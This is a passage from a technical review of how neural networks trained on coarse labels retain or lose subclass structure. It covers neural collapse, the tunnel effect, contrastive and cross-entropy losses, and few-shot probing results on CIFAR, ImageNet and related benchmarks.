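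$$\tau_{\text{fit}}\sim\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_1},\qquad \tau_{\text{collapse}}\sim\frac{1}{\lambda\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_2},$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set how small the two quantities must be. Dividing the weight decay by ten makes the guaranteed collapse ten times later but doesn't delay fitting. These are times by which each event must have happened, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out an earlier collapse.

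Experiments on handwritten digits support the idea that within-class variance falls only after a network has fitted its training labels. Sakamoto and Sato started a four-layer network with weights eight times larger than usual, which is known to delay improvement in accuracy on new pictures until long after the network has fitted the training set. The within-class variance fell when this accuracy rose, and stronger weight decay made both happen sooner.

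Their measure of variance is more informative about subclasses than NC1 because it includes every direction in feature space. It divides the total within-class variance by the square of the greatest feature length. If every superclass consists of two equally common subclasses whose means are $\delta$ apart, in units of that length, the variance is at least $\delta^2/4$. So if the variance is 0.01, the subclass means are at most 0.2 apart.

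Sakamoto and Sato also show how this limits information when random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every scaled feature. If $V$ is the within-class variance, the noisy features contain at most $V/(2\sigma^2)$ nats of information about the picture beyond its label (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With $V=0.001$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the limit is about 0.07 bits, far less than the 1 bit needed to tell two equally common subclasses apart. With $\sigma=0.001$, the limit is 500 nats, which is too high to rule out telling them apart. Whether the subclasses become unreadable therefore depends on how precisely the features are read.

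This suggests that stopping training soon after the network fits the coarse labels, or using weaker weight decay, could help keep the subclasses. These methods are untested for subclasses, and weight decay had no effect on subclass structure in Yang and colleagues' simulations.

### Broad categories come first, even with fine labels

Networks trained on fine labels learn broad distinctions first. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained several architectures on the 1,000 ImageNet categories and checked whether each prediction fell into the right broad group (animals, artifacts or everything else). Mistaking one breed of dog for another therefore counted as correct. For comparison, they also split the categories at random into three groups of the same sizes.

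A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on the real groups after 6 epochs, and on the random groups after 64. The real and random groups were the same sizes, so the difference isn't due to three groups being easier to guess than 1,000 categories. Malashin and colleagues saw the same tendency in CIFAR-100 and in a text classifier. They attribute it to shared features occurring more often.

Malashin and colleagues compared the distances between labels in the network with those in WordNet, and found a rise and decline like the one in the synthetic languages. For the top layers, the correlation rose quickly in the first five epochs, reached about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then fell. They measured the distances after reducing the features to ten dimensions with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, so the exact shape of the curve may partly depend on that step.

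Coarse labels give the network less reason to go on to learn the narrow categories. In the theory of Hong and colleagues, its responses to subclass features and to features the subclasses share start out about equal, but by the end of training the subclass responses are weaker by a factor roughly proportional to the number of subclasses. On this account, subclass features in a natural superclass never become strong, so stopping training early would recover little. Kleinman and colleagues did see subclass information rise and then fall, but their even and odd superclasses share no obvious feature, so the network presumably had to recognise individual categories.

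### Earlier layers and the tunnel effect

Collapse also occurs below the last hidden layer. Galanti and Galanti (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 and checked at each layer whether training pictures were closest to the mean of their own class. In networks with eight or more hidden layers, almost every picture was, from the eighth layer onwards. A network with three hidden layers fitted the training data without collapsing.

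*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes such networks as having two parts. The early layers, the "extractor", make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, the "tunnel", compress the features and add little accuracy. The paper defines the start of the tunnel as the layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the tunnel started at layer 7 of 19 in a VGG-19 and at about layer 20 of 34 in a ResNet-34. Inside the VGG-19's tunnel, the features of same-class images moved closer together while the class means moved apart.

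The compression made the features less useful for categories outside the training set. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes at every layer. In most cases the probe worked best on the last layer before the tunnel and got worse after it. Training on fewer classes tended to produce a longer tunnel. A ResNet-34 trained on 3 of the 10 classes in CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, had a tunnel that began at layer 9, compared with layer 17 when it was trained on all 10.

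Both findings suggest probing earlier layers of a coarse-trained network, because it has few labels. But Masarczyk and colleagues reduced the number of classes by leaving out the pictures in some classes, not by merging labels. A network with the merged label "airplane or dog" is still trained on both kinds of picture, so it may need a longer extractor than one trained on fewer kinds. The new CIFAR-100 classes were also not subclasses of the network's training classes.

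Saving an earlier copy of the network may not avoid the compression. In a VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers' features fell close to the number of classes within the first 75 training steps. This rank ignores directions whose variance is less than a thousandth of the largest (a standard deviation below about 3% of the largest), and subclasses could remain separable along those directions. They could also remain separable along the few directions the rank counts, since a linear classifier can separate ten tight groups arranged in a circle in two dimensions.

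Later layers sometimes represent categories more clearly than earlier ones. In the networks that Malashin and colleagues trained on fine labels, probes on higher layers were consistently more accurate for both broad and narrow categories. This makes sense, because those networks needed the narrow distinctions right up to the output. In the transformers of Zhao and colleagues, the pattern varied by language. In the first language, similarities between labels could remain visible in early and middle layers after fading from the last one. In the other two, the upper layers often combined strong semantic structure with a strong influence of the labels.

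Later work on large pretrained models reports similar results, though not for subclasses of a coarse label. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) finds that the best layer to probe is earlier when the new data are less like the pretraining data, and *The Generalization Ridge* (2025) reports a peak in the middle layers of language models.

The tunnel could also help explain why the best layer for finding subclasses depends on the architecture. Nguyen and Kornblith found that clustering recovered subclasses best at the end of a ResNet-50 but at an earlier layer of VGG-16. Masarczyk and colleagues found that the tunnel took up more than 60% of a VGG-19's layers on CIFAR-10 and only about 40% of a ResNet-34's, so a larger share of the VGG's layers can compress away distinctions that its labels don't require.

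## Does the choice of training loss decide whether subclasses survive?

Most of the networks discussed so far learned with cross-entropy, which lets subclasses such as airplanes and dogs differ along any direction the head ignores. Supervised contrastive learning instead trains the features without a head, by comparing pictures with one another, so any difference between two pictures with the same label tends to raise the loss, whatever direction it lies in. The resulting disappearance of subclasses is usually called class collapse.

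### Why one point per class is optimal

Let $z_i$ be the features of picture $i$, scaled to a fixed length $\rho$, and let $P_i$ be the other pictures in the same training batch that share its label. The supervised contrastive loss for picture $i$ is

$$\ell_i=-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k)}.$$

The fraction is large when $z_i$ lines up better with $z_j$ than with the rest of the batch. Graf, Hofer and colleagues prove in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) that the total loss is lowest when all training pictures with the same label sit at a single point and the points for different labels are equally spaced, as in neural collapse.

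A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose $p$ other pictures in the batch share the label of picture $i$ and $q$ do not. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average inner products of $z_i$ with these two groups. The exponential function is convex, so replacing the inner products in each group by their average can only lower the sum in the denominator. This gives

$$\ell_i\ \ge\ \log\big(p\,e^{a}+q\,e^{b}\big)-a=\log\big(p+q\,e^{\,b-a}\big).$$

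The bound falls as $a$ rises and $b$ falls. $a$ is at most $\rho^2$, which it reaches only when all features with that label are identical. In a large dataset with $K$ equally common labels, $b$ can't on average be lower than $-a/(K-1)$, because the squared length of the sum of all features can't be negative. The bound is therefore lowest when $a=\rho^2$ and $b=-\rho^2/(K-1)$, where all features with the same label sit at a single point.

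The full proof is harder because a batch with unequal numbers of each label can have a different best arrangement, so Graf and colleagues sum the loss over every possible batch. They also treat the features as unconstrained.

The average inner product within a class equals $\rho^2$ minus the within-class variance, so any distance between subclass means lowers it, even if no linear head would use the direction that separates them.

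Graf and colleagues prove that cross-entropy has the same collapsed optimum as the contrastive loss if the features can't exceed a fixed length. The two losses differ in how close training gets to it. In their experiments with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the contrastive loss gathered the pictures more tightly around their class means and spaced the means more evenly. The contrastive networks also had more trouble fitting randomly flipped labels, and on CIFAR-10 they could not fit the training set once more than 80% of the labels were flipped. Networks trained with this loss thus seem to have difficulty merging unrelated pictures. That might protect the subclasses of a superclass whose members are dissimilar, but the experiment didn't test this.

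### Animals, vehicles and the ten categories inside them

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, measured how much subclass information different losses leave behind. Their test, which they call coarse-to-fine transfer, is a fine-label probe on the last layer of a coarse-trained network. Their datasets were

- CIFAR-10 with two labels, animal and vehicle;
- CIFAR-100 with its 20 official superclasses, in a balanced version and one with some subclasses much rarer than others;
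- MNIST digits labelled as below 5 or not;
- TinyImageNet, with 200 categories in 67 superclasses.

The networks were small vision transformers. Those trained with a contrastive loss also had a head trained on the coarse labels with cross-entropy. The table gives the probe's subclass accuracy in per cent, with a plain average in the last column.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, unbalanced | MNIST | TinyImageNet | Average |
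|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 71.1 | 54.2 | 56.4 | 98.7 | 44.4 | 65.0 |
| Supervised contrastive | 51.8 | 56.1 | 49.8 | 95.4 | 43.9 | 59.4 |
| Supervised contrastive with spreading term | 77.1 | 58.7 | 53.5 | 98.5 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| The same with an autoencoder | 79.1 | 65.0 | 59.7 | 99.0 | 49.6 | 70.5 |
| Self-supervised contrastive | 77.6 | 60.5 | 56.4 | 98.4 | 44.9 | 67.6 |

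In the first entry, a linear probe on a network trained with cross-entropy on only "animal" and "vehicle" labels still identified the correct one of ten categories, such as dog or bird, 71% of the time. Contrastive networks trained on all ten categories reached about 90–92%, so accuracy was roughly 20 points lower with coarse training.

According to Hui and colleagues' argument, complete collapse would have limited the probe to 20%, both here and on the balanced CIFAR-100. Even the supervised contrastive network scored well above that, at 51.8% and 56.1%.

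### Spreading a class out

The spreading term that Chen and colleagues added works within each superclass. For picture $i$ it is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_{i'}/\tau)}{\sum_{j\in P_i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)},$$

where $i'$ is a randomly cropped, flipped or otherwise altered copy of the picture and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Training with this term draws a picture towards its own copy and away from other pictures with the same label. The full loss gives the term a weight $\alpha$ and the supervised contrastive loss a weight $1-\alpha$.

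Chen and colleagues report an average gain of 11.1 points over supervised contrastive training. Part of that gain comes from the autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the pictures. They append its features to the first network's. The spreading term alone accounts for 7.3 points. Its effect was largest on CIFAR-10 (25.3 points) and much smaller on CIFAR-100 (2.6 points). They suggest that collapse happens more easily with two labels than with 20.

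Most of those 7.3 points only recover accuracy lost by using the supervised contrastive loss. Plain cross-entropy averages 65.0%, less than two points below the version with the spreading term, and does better on the unbalanced CIFAR-100. The self-supervised loss, which groups only altered copies of the same picture, does slightly better than either, although its network also learned the coarse labels through the head. These results therefore support avoiding the supervised contrastive loss more strongly than they support any particular alternative.

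Spreading a class out in feature space doesn't by itself keep its subclasses together. If the network is flexible enough to swap a dog and a bird in that space, every inner product in the loss can stay the same. Chen and colleagues therefore bound the probe's error by the ratio of pictures' typical distance from their subclass centre to their typical distance from the class centre, so a larger spread helps only if each subclass stays compact.

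Altered copies of the images seem to provide the compactness. Two photographs of dogs can look more alike after cropping and flipping, so a network that gives each photograph and its copies the same features will tend to give different dogs similar features. When Chen and colleagues removed these alterations from the spreading term, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.1% to 41.7%, which is worse than with no spreading term.

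No loss did well on very similar subclasses. On bird species, the probe reached 8.2% after cross-entropy and at most 9.1% with any of the additions. On dog breeds, it reached 14.9% after cross-entropy and at most 20.8% with any addition.

### Learned early, then forgotten

Supervised contrastive training can come much closer to complete collapse than Chen and colleagues' results suggest. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 with this loss on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 and fitted probes for the 100 subclasses during training. Probe accuracy rose for about 200 epochs, reaching around 80% for some subclasses, such as roads and rockets. It then fell, although accuracy on the superclasses never did.

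In one comparison of losses on the same dataset, the supervised contrastive network reached a subclass accuracy of 26.1%, not far above the 20% limit. Chen and colleagues got 56.1% with the same superclasses, using a transformer with a cross-entropy head, dropout and label smoothing. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but neither study tests them separately.

The rise and fall resembles what Kleinman and colleagues saw with cross-entropy. Xue and colleagues try to explain it with a linear model of dogs and cats, which can be fluffy or not. Leaving out background features, a picture is

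$$x=y\,\phi_1v_1+(s\,\phi_2+\mu)\,v_2+\xi,$$

where $y=\pm1$ is the label, $s=\pm1$ the subclass, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the perpendicular directions for species and fluffiness. The constants $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ set the strength of each feature, $\mu$ is the average fluffiness, and $\xi$ is noise. The network computes $Wx+b$ and trains on a simpler contrastive loss that suits the mathematics.

Every solution with the lowest possible loss gives all training pictures of dogs the same features, but some of these solutions still separate fluffy from smooth dogs almost perfectly in new pictures. These solutions respond to fluffiness, but in training pictures they also use the noise in each picture to cancel that response. New pictures contain different noise, so the response to fluffiness remains.

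Such a solution needs large weights. Take $\mu=0$, and suppose that one feature responds to fluffiness with weight $w$ and that the noise in each picture has strength $\sigma$ in a direction of its own. Each of $N$ training pictures then needs a cancelling weight of about $\phi_2w/\sigma$, and together these weights have a length of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\phi_2\,w}{\sigma}.$$

The solution with the smallest weights sets $w$ to zero. Xue and colleagues prove that no linear probe can then identify the subclass better than chance. If $\mu$ is non-zero, some response to fluffiness remains, but it shrinks as the number of training pictures grows.

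This minimum-norm argument shows that collapse on the training pictures doesn't by itself determine what happens on new ones. It explains the forgetting only if gradient descent reaches a solution with small weights. Xue and colleagues conjecture that it does, since gradient descent often finds simple solutions, but they don't prove it for this loss. Their evidence for the forgetting comes from the ResNet-18 and simulations of the linear model, where the four groups of pictures separated cleanly and later merged in pairs.

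They do prove the early learning, under the condition $1+\mu^2>\phi_1^2$. Then what the two class centres have in common outweighs what separates them, so gradient descent learns the common part first. Average fluffiness is in the common part, so the network learns to respond to it even though it doesn't help to tell dogs from cats. Subclass features in photographs may not appear early for the same reason.

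### Adding a loss that ignores the labels

Xue and colleagues also analyse a weighted sum of the supervised contrastive loss and a self-supervised one. The self-supervised part favours any feature that helps tell pictures apart, including fluffiness, so ignoring the subclass now raises the loss. Even the solution with the smallest weights can then respond to the subclass.

However, if a network trained with the self-supervised loss alone has too few features to represent everything that varies, the minimum-norm solution keeps only what varies most, which could be the background. Adding the supervised loss reserves some features for the label, but the subclass survives only if it varies more than the irrelevant attributes that compete for the remaining features.

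On CIFAR-100, a sum with 80% of the weight on the supervised part raised subclass accuracy from 26.1% to 41.4%.

How much self-supervision is enough? Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, derive the exact threshold for features of length 1 when the self-supervised loss has weight $\alpha$ and the supervised one $1-\alpha$. Suppose there are $K$ labels with $n$ pictures each, and start from complete collapse. Moving the pictures of each class slightly apart weakens the attraction between them, which raises the loss in proportion to $1-\alpha$. It also reduces the denominators, which lowers the loss. Spreading out pays when the second effect is larger:

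$$1-\alpha\ <\ \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{E-1}{E+K-1},\qquad E=\exp\!\Big(\frac{K}{(K-1)\,\tau}\Big).$$

Lee and colleagues prove that the optimum avoids collapse exactly when this condition holds. In the formula for large $n$, the required weight depends strongly on the temperature.

| Labels | Temperature $\tau$ | Smallest self-supervised weight that prevents collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.804 |
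| 10 | 0.5 | 0.549 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.00015 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.036 |

At the common temperature of $\tau=0.1$, almost any amount of self-supervision is enough, although $\alpha$ must always exceed $1/n$. With few labels, as in coarse training, the requirement is also mild at higher temperatures. Because training uses batches, Lee and colleagues replaced $n$ with the number of images per label in a batch. The predicted spread then matched the spread they measured in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

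But a class that hasn't collapsed may still have no subclasses in it. In the optimum that Lee and colleagues describe, all pictures with the same label are equally far from each other, so a dog would be as far from another dog as from an airplane that shares its label. The theory treats pictures as points that can move freely, so it doesn't determine which of them end up as neighbours. Chen and colleagues argue that this depends on the network and the altered copies.

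Lee and colleagues object to Chen and colleagues' spreading term because minimising it alone can push pictures with the same label further apart than pictures with different labels. They recommend the ordinary self-supervised loss instead. Chen and colleagues had tested a combination that included this kind of loss, and it averaged 65.2% on their five datasets, against 66.7% for their own term. The problem Lee and colleagues describe can occur in principle, but it did little harm at the weights Chen and colleagues used.

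The weight on the self-supervised loss can also have a modest effect. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet categories and fitted probes for 11 other datasets. Average accuracy was 68.0% with no self-supervision, peaked at 69.1% when the supervised and self-supervised losses had equal weights, and dropped to 63.1% with self-supervision alone. These datasets test transfer to new categories, not to subclasses, but near-complete collapse without self-supervision might be expected to lower accuracy by more than 1.1 points.

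One likely reason is that contrastive training normally puts a small extra network, the projector, between the features and the loss, and researchers discard it after training. In these networks, the projector's outputs had almost no within-class variance, but the probe used the layers before the projector. Those layers could keep distinctions that the projector removed.

### Cross-entropy, label smoothing and squared error

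Among losses that do use a head, plain cross-entropy leaves the most variation within classes. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50s on the 1,000 ImageNet categories with nine losses and regularisers, eight networks for each. They measured class separation as

$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

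where the two distances are averages over pairs of pictures from the same class and over all pairs, and the distance between two pictures is one minus the cosine of the angle between their features. Complete collapse gives a value of 1. They then froze the networks and fitted linear classifiers for other datasets.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Car models (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Cat and dog breeds (%) |
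|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 75.2 | 92.9 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 56.3 | 84.7 |

Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. The results for car models are the most relevant to subclasses, because ImageNet has broad labels such as "sports car" and "convertible" but none for particular models. In contrast, 25 of the 37 cat and dog breeds are themselves ImageNet categories, and label smoothing helped slightly on the breeds. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that high separation makes a network better at the classes it trained on but worse at others.

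The form of the losses suggests why their effects differ. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct label's lead over the other scores grows, so pictures with the same label can have very different leads. With label smoothing, the loss is lowest at one particular lead. For 10 labels and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct label and 0.01 for each of the others, so the best lead is $\log(0.91/0.01)\approx4.5$. Squared error also sets an exact target for every score. Label smoothing and squared error therefore push pictures with the same label towards the same scores, and so towards the same position along the directions that the head uses.

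A classification head uses nearly half of the 2,048 directions in a ResNet-50's features when it has 1,000 labels, but at most two when it has two labels. Label smoothing could therefore affect subclasses less in a coarse-trained network. Chen and colleagues' cross-entropy network used label smoothing and still reached 71% on the ten categories. Squared error looks riskier, since Nguyen and Kornblith found that it made subclasses harder to cluster in the last layers of coarse-trained networks.

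The choice of loss mostly affects a network's last layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained with different losses had similar activations through the first two thirds of their depth. When they retrained all the weights on each new dataset, the differences between losses nearly disappeared. On car models, the squared-error network reached 91.4%, compared with 91.3% for cross-entropy. A poor choice of loss therefore matters mainly when someone keeps the features fixed and replaces only the head.

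### The price of keeping the spread

For features of length 1, Lee and colleagues show that the within-class and between-class variances add up to at most 1, so more spread inside classes leaves less distance between them. But moderate spread need not reduce that distance much. A within-class variance of 0.13, which gave the best transfer in their ImageNet experiment, still allows class means of length $\sqrt{0.87}\approx0.93$, compared with 1 under complete collapse.

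Preserving subclasses need not lower coarse accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that adding the spreading term to the supervised contrastive loss raised coarse accuracy from 96.5% to 98.1% on animals and vehicles, and from 77.2% to 78.3% on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100. It didn't lower coarse accuracy on any of their datasets. On a version of CIFAR-100 with a distracting random signal added, Xue and colleagues' combined loss raised subclass accuracy from 28.1% to 35.7% and superclass accuracy from 61.1% to 63.9%.

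Kornblith and colleagues trained networks with a version of cross-entropy that uses only the angles between features and weights, and varied its temperature. Raising the temperature makes classes more compact, and they did find a drawback when classes became extremely compact.

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Class separation | Car models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 62.9 |
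| 0.03 | 77.5 | 0.475 | 51.8 |
| 0.05 | 77.6 | 0.634 | 38.6 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 25.7 |

Lowering the temperature from the highest value in the table to 0.03 doubles accuracy on car models and lowers ImageNet accuracy by only 0.1 points. Gaining another 11 points on car models lowers ImageNet accuracy by a further 2.6 points. ImageNet's labels are already fine-grained, so the exact trade-off may differ for a network trained on a handful of superclasses, but much of the compression in the standard task brought no gain in accuracy.

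## How well can fine labels be read out when some labelled examples are given?

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) used the WordNet hierarchy to reduce ImageNet's 1,000 categories to 127. They trained AlexNet, one of the first successful deep image classifiers, on these 127 categories, then gave each test picture the fine label of its nearest neighbour in feature space. Accuracy was "only about 15% lower" than when they used the same procedure with an AlexNet trained on all 1,000 categories.

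Of the 127 labels, 65 were unmerged original categories, which Huh and colleagues excluded from the test. The remaining 62 superclasses contained 935 categories, or about 15 each. If the network had mapped every image in a superclass to the same point, accuracy could not have exceeded about 7%, so a lot of subclass structure must have survived.

The exact size of the loss is unclear because the reported 15% could mean 15 percentage points or 15% of the baseline. Huh and colleagues also leave unclear which layer they measured, naming the last hidden layer in their text but the output layer in a caption. They tested only AlexNet and raised the question of whether deeper networks would behave the same way.

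### The same labels with a ResNet-50

In *Grafit*, Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 with cross-entropy on the same 127 labels and tested it on all 1,000 categories. They classified each picture by a vote among the 10 to 30 most similar training pictures, weighted by similarity. This was right 54.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on the fine labels. Accuracy could not have exceeded 12.7% if the network had represented all the subclasses within each coarse label identically.

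A likely reason for the 23-point gap is that nearest neighbours, like k-means, are sensitive to variation unrelated to the subclass, so the picture closest to one of a terrier may show a spaniel in the same position. A shortage of labels can't explain the gap, because the vote could use the fine labels of all the training pictures, about 1.28 million.

A linear classifier can ignore such variation, and here the gap almost disappeared, with 78.1% after coarse training and 79.3% after fine training. The 78.1% would be the most encouraging result in this literature if the rest of the network stayed frozen.

 

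It is safer to treat 78.1% as an upper estimate of a probe's accuracy, because Touvron and colleagues may have retrained the whole network in this step. They describe it as fine-tuning a linear classifier, which suggests frozen features, but all the networks they compared this way scored between 77.4% and 79.3%, regardless of training method or labels. Retraining the whole network would produce similarly uniform scores, as Kornblith and colleagues found on new datasets.

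The training recipe matters too. On CIFAR-100, which has 20 superclasses and 100 subclasses, the nearest-neighbour vote reached 71.8%, compared with 54.2% for an earlier cross-entropy baseline. Touvron and colleagues attribute the improvement to better optimisation.

### One labelled picture per subclass

Bukchin, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels*, make the task much harder by supplying only one labelled picture of each subclass. They train a network on superclasses, freeze it, and scale its features to length 1. They then fit a logistic regression to these pictures and five altered copies of each, and average the accuracy over 1,000 random draws.

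They report results for a 5-way test, in which the classifier chooses among five random subclasses, and an all-way test, in which it chooses among all of them. The 5-way scores are very weak evidence about whether a network distinguishes subclasses within a superclass, because the five subclasses mostly come from different superclasses. In living-17, which has 17 superclasses of four subclasses each, five random subclasses come from 4.57 different superclasses on average. A network that merged the subclasses within each superclass, but never confused one superclass with another, would therefore get about 91% right. The fine-trained network scored 91.1% and the coarse-trained one 85.1%.

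The all-way scores are more useful. The table gives them in per cent for ResNet-50s trained for 200 epochs. (Entity-13 has 20 subclasses per superclass in this version, not the four that Nguyen and Kornblith used.)

| Dataset | Superclasses | Subclasses | Limit under complete collapse | Coarse-trained | Fine-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 17 | 68 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 59.0 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26 | 104 | 25.0 | 33.5 | 47.7 |
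| Entity-13 | 13 | 260 | 5.0 | 17.5 | 50.2 |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 240 | 12.5 | 24.0 | 56.5 |

The coarse-trained networks beat the limit on every dataset, but their accuracy is only between a quarter and two fifths of the way from the limit to that of the fine-trained networks. This comparison somewhat understates how much subclass information they retain, because the limit assumes perfect recognition of superclasses. On living-17, the one-shot classifier picked the right superclass only 81% of the time. When choosing among the four subclasses of a single superclass, it was right 37% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

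On CIFAR-100, by contrast, two versions of the coarse-trained network scored 26.2% and 27.4%, and the better fine-trained network scored only 28.8%. The classifier, which had a single example per subclass, seems to have limited all three scores, so the test could hardly detect a difference between the networks' features.

### Reading the features a little earlier

Bukchin and colleagues trained one of the networks, using only coarse labels and cross-entropy, with two additional layers between the features and the head, then removed those layers before the test. Its accuracy within a superclass of living-17 was 46.6%, almost ten points higher than without the additional layers. On entity-13, all-way accuracy rose from 17.5% to 31.2%. However, the one-shot classifier recognised superclasses less well, with accuracy on living-17 falling from 81% to 51%.

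This fits the idea that subclasses merge mostly in the layers nearest the output. *Twofold Debiasing Enhances Fine-Grained Learning with Coarse Labels* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by freezing a coarse-trained network and training a fine-label classifier on the output of each layer. Fine-label accuracy fell with depth, with the largest drop at the deepest layer.

### How much comes from the self-supervised loss?

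Bukchin and colleagues' own method, ANCOR, adds a contrastive loss that spreads pictures out within each superclass, much like the spreading term of Chen and colleagues. This conflicts with cross-entropy, which draws all pictures of a superclass towards the head's weight vector for it, $W_y$. Before computing the contrastive loss, ANCOR therefore replaces the features $x$ with

$$\frac{\hat x-\hat W_y}{\|\hat x-\hat W_y\|},$$

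where the hats mean scaling to length 1. What remains is mostly the direction in which a picture lies from the weight vector, so the pictures can spread out around that vector without moving much further from it.

ANCOR raised one-shot accuracy on living-17 from 33.8% to 45.1%. Longer training shows that the 45.1% figure does not measure how much subclass information a network keeps when trained on coarse labels. The table gives all-way accuracy in per cent after 200 and 800 epochs.

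| Training | Living-17, 200 | Living-17, 800 | Entity-13, 200 | Entity-13, 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse labels only | 33.8 | 29.1 | 17.5 | 11.2 |
| Self-supervised only | 18.6 | 46.7 | 33.1 | 49.0 |
| Both (ANCOR) | 45.1 | 58.2 | 42.3 | 50.7 |
| Fine labels | 59.0 | 64.7 | 50.2 | 64.3 |

After 800 epochs on entity-13, a network trained without labels came within two points of ANCOR, while the network trained only on coarse labels had got worse. The coarse-label network's 5-way accuracy on living-17 rose from 85.1% to 89.0%, so both of its scores moved towards the values expected under complete collapse, which are 91% for the 5-way test and 25% for the other. Bukchin and colleagues conclude that long training on coarse labels reduces the variation within superclasses, which agrees with the decline Kleinman and colleagues saw. The 5-way test can therefore be misleading, because accuracy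 on it can rise as that variation shrinks.

Coarse labels contribute more when there are more of them. In Touvron and colleagues' experiments with 127 ImageNet labels, coarse labels alone gave a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 54.7%, a self-supervised loss alone gave 41.7%, and the two together gave 65.0%. In *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020), a network trained on only 11 coarse labels did worse on the 1,000 fine categories than one trained with no labels. Adding the 11 labels to self-supervised training still raised the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour had the right fine label from 42.8% to 51.4%.

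Touvron and colleagues varied the coarseness of the training labels on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of wildlife photographs with 8,142 species. Their full method always includes a self-supervised loss, and with that loss alone it identified 15.9% of species correctly. Adding labels for the six kingdoms raised this only to 20.4%, while training on 272 orders gave 42.7% and training on the species themselves gave 67.7%.

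### Why the number of examples matters

A one-shot score can be low even when the subclasses are almost perfectly separable. Suppose two subclass means are $r$ noise widths apart, and the noise is equally strong in all $d$ directions. Someone estimates each mean from $k$ labelled pictures and assigns new pictures to the nearer estimate. Ignoring the smaller error in the position of the midpoint, the accuracy is about

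$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sqrt{1+2d/(k r^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term $2d/(kr^2)$ comes from noise in the estimated means, which tilts the boundary in directions that have nothing to do with the subclass. For 512 features this gives:

| Labelled pictures per subclass | Accuracy, means 4 noise widths apart | Accuracy, means 2 noise widths apart |
|---|---|---|
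| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 10 | 77% | 58% |
| 100 | 94% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 84% |

Halving the distance between two subclasses lowers the best possible accuracy by 14 points and greatly increases the number of labelled examples needed to reach it. With ten examples per subclass, the subclasses in the closer pair look almost indistinguishable.

Regularisation can also hide a small difference between subclasses. If the subclass means are $\delta$ apart along one direction, a logistic probe needs a weight of $4/\delta$ along it to put the log-odds at $\pm2$ at the two means. The usual penalty grows with the square of the weight, so when $\delta$ is ten times smaller, the penalty for the same log-odds is a hundred times larger. A strongly penalised probe may therefore give the subclasses near-equal probabilities, even with plenty of examples. Weakening the penalty helps,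 but with few examples it also lets the probe fit noise, so detecting a small difference often requires both a weak penalty and many labels.

More labels cannot help if the subclasses have merged. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for an encoder that has fully collapsed under supervised contrastive training. Their probe uses the mean features of each subclass as its weights, and a prediction counts as correct only if the right subclass is more probable than the wrong one by some fixed factor. As the training set and the number of fine labels grow, the two probabilities become equal, so the error approaches 100%.

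Real networks fall between these cases. Bukchin and colleagues tested networks on tieredImageNet, another subset of ImageNet, using fine categories from superclasses that the networks had not trained on. With one labelled example per category, 5-way accuracy was 61.6% after coarse training and 70.2% after fine training. With five examples, accuracy rose to 75.7% and 85.0%, so the gap stayed at around nine points.

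### Borrowing examples from the coarse training set

The 2025 method by Zhao, Jin and colleagues improves both the features and the use of scarce labels. It keeps the coarse-label and contrastive losses of ANCOR and adds two more. One trains a second network to reconstruct the picture from several layers at once, and the other keeps the final features close to those of intermediate layers, where fine distinctions are easier to read out.

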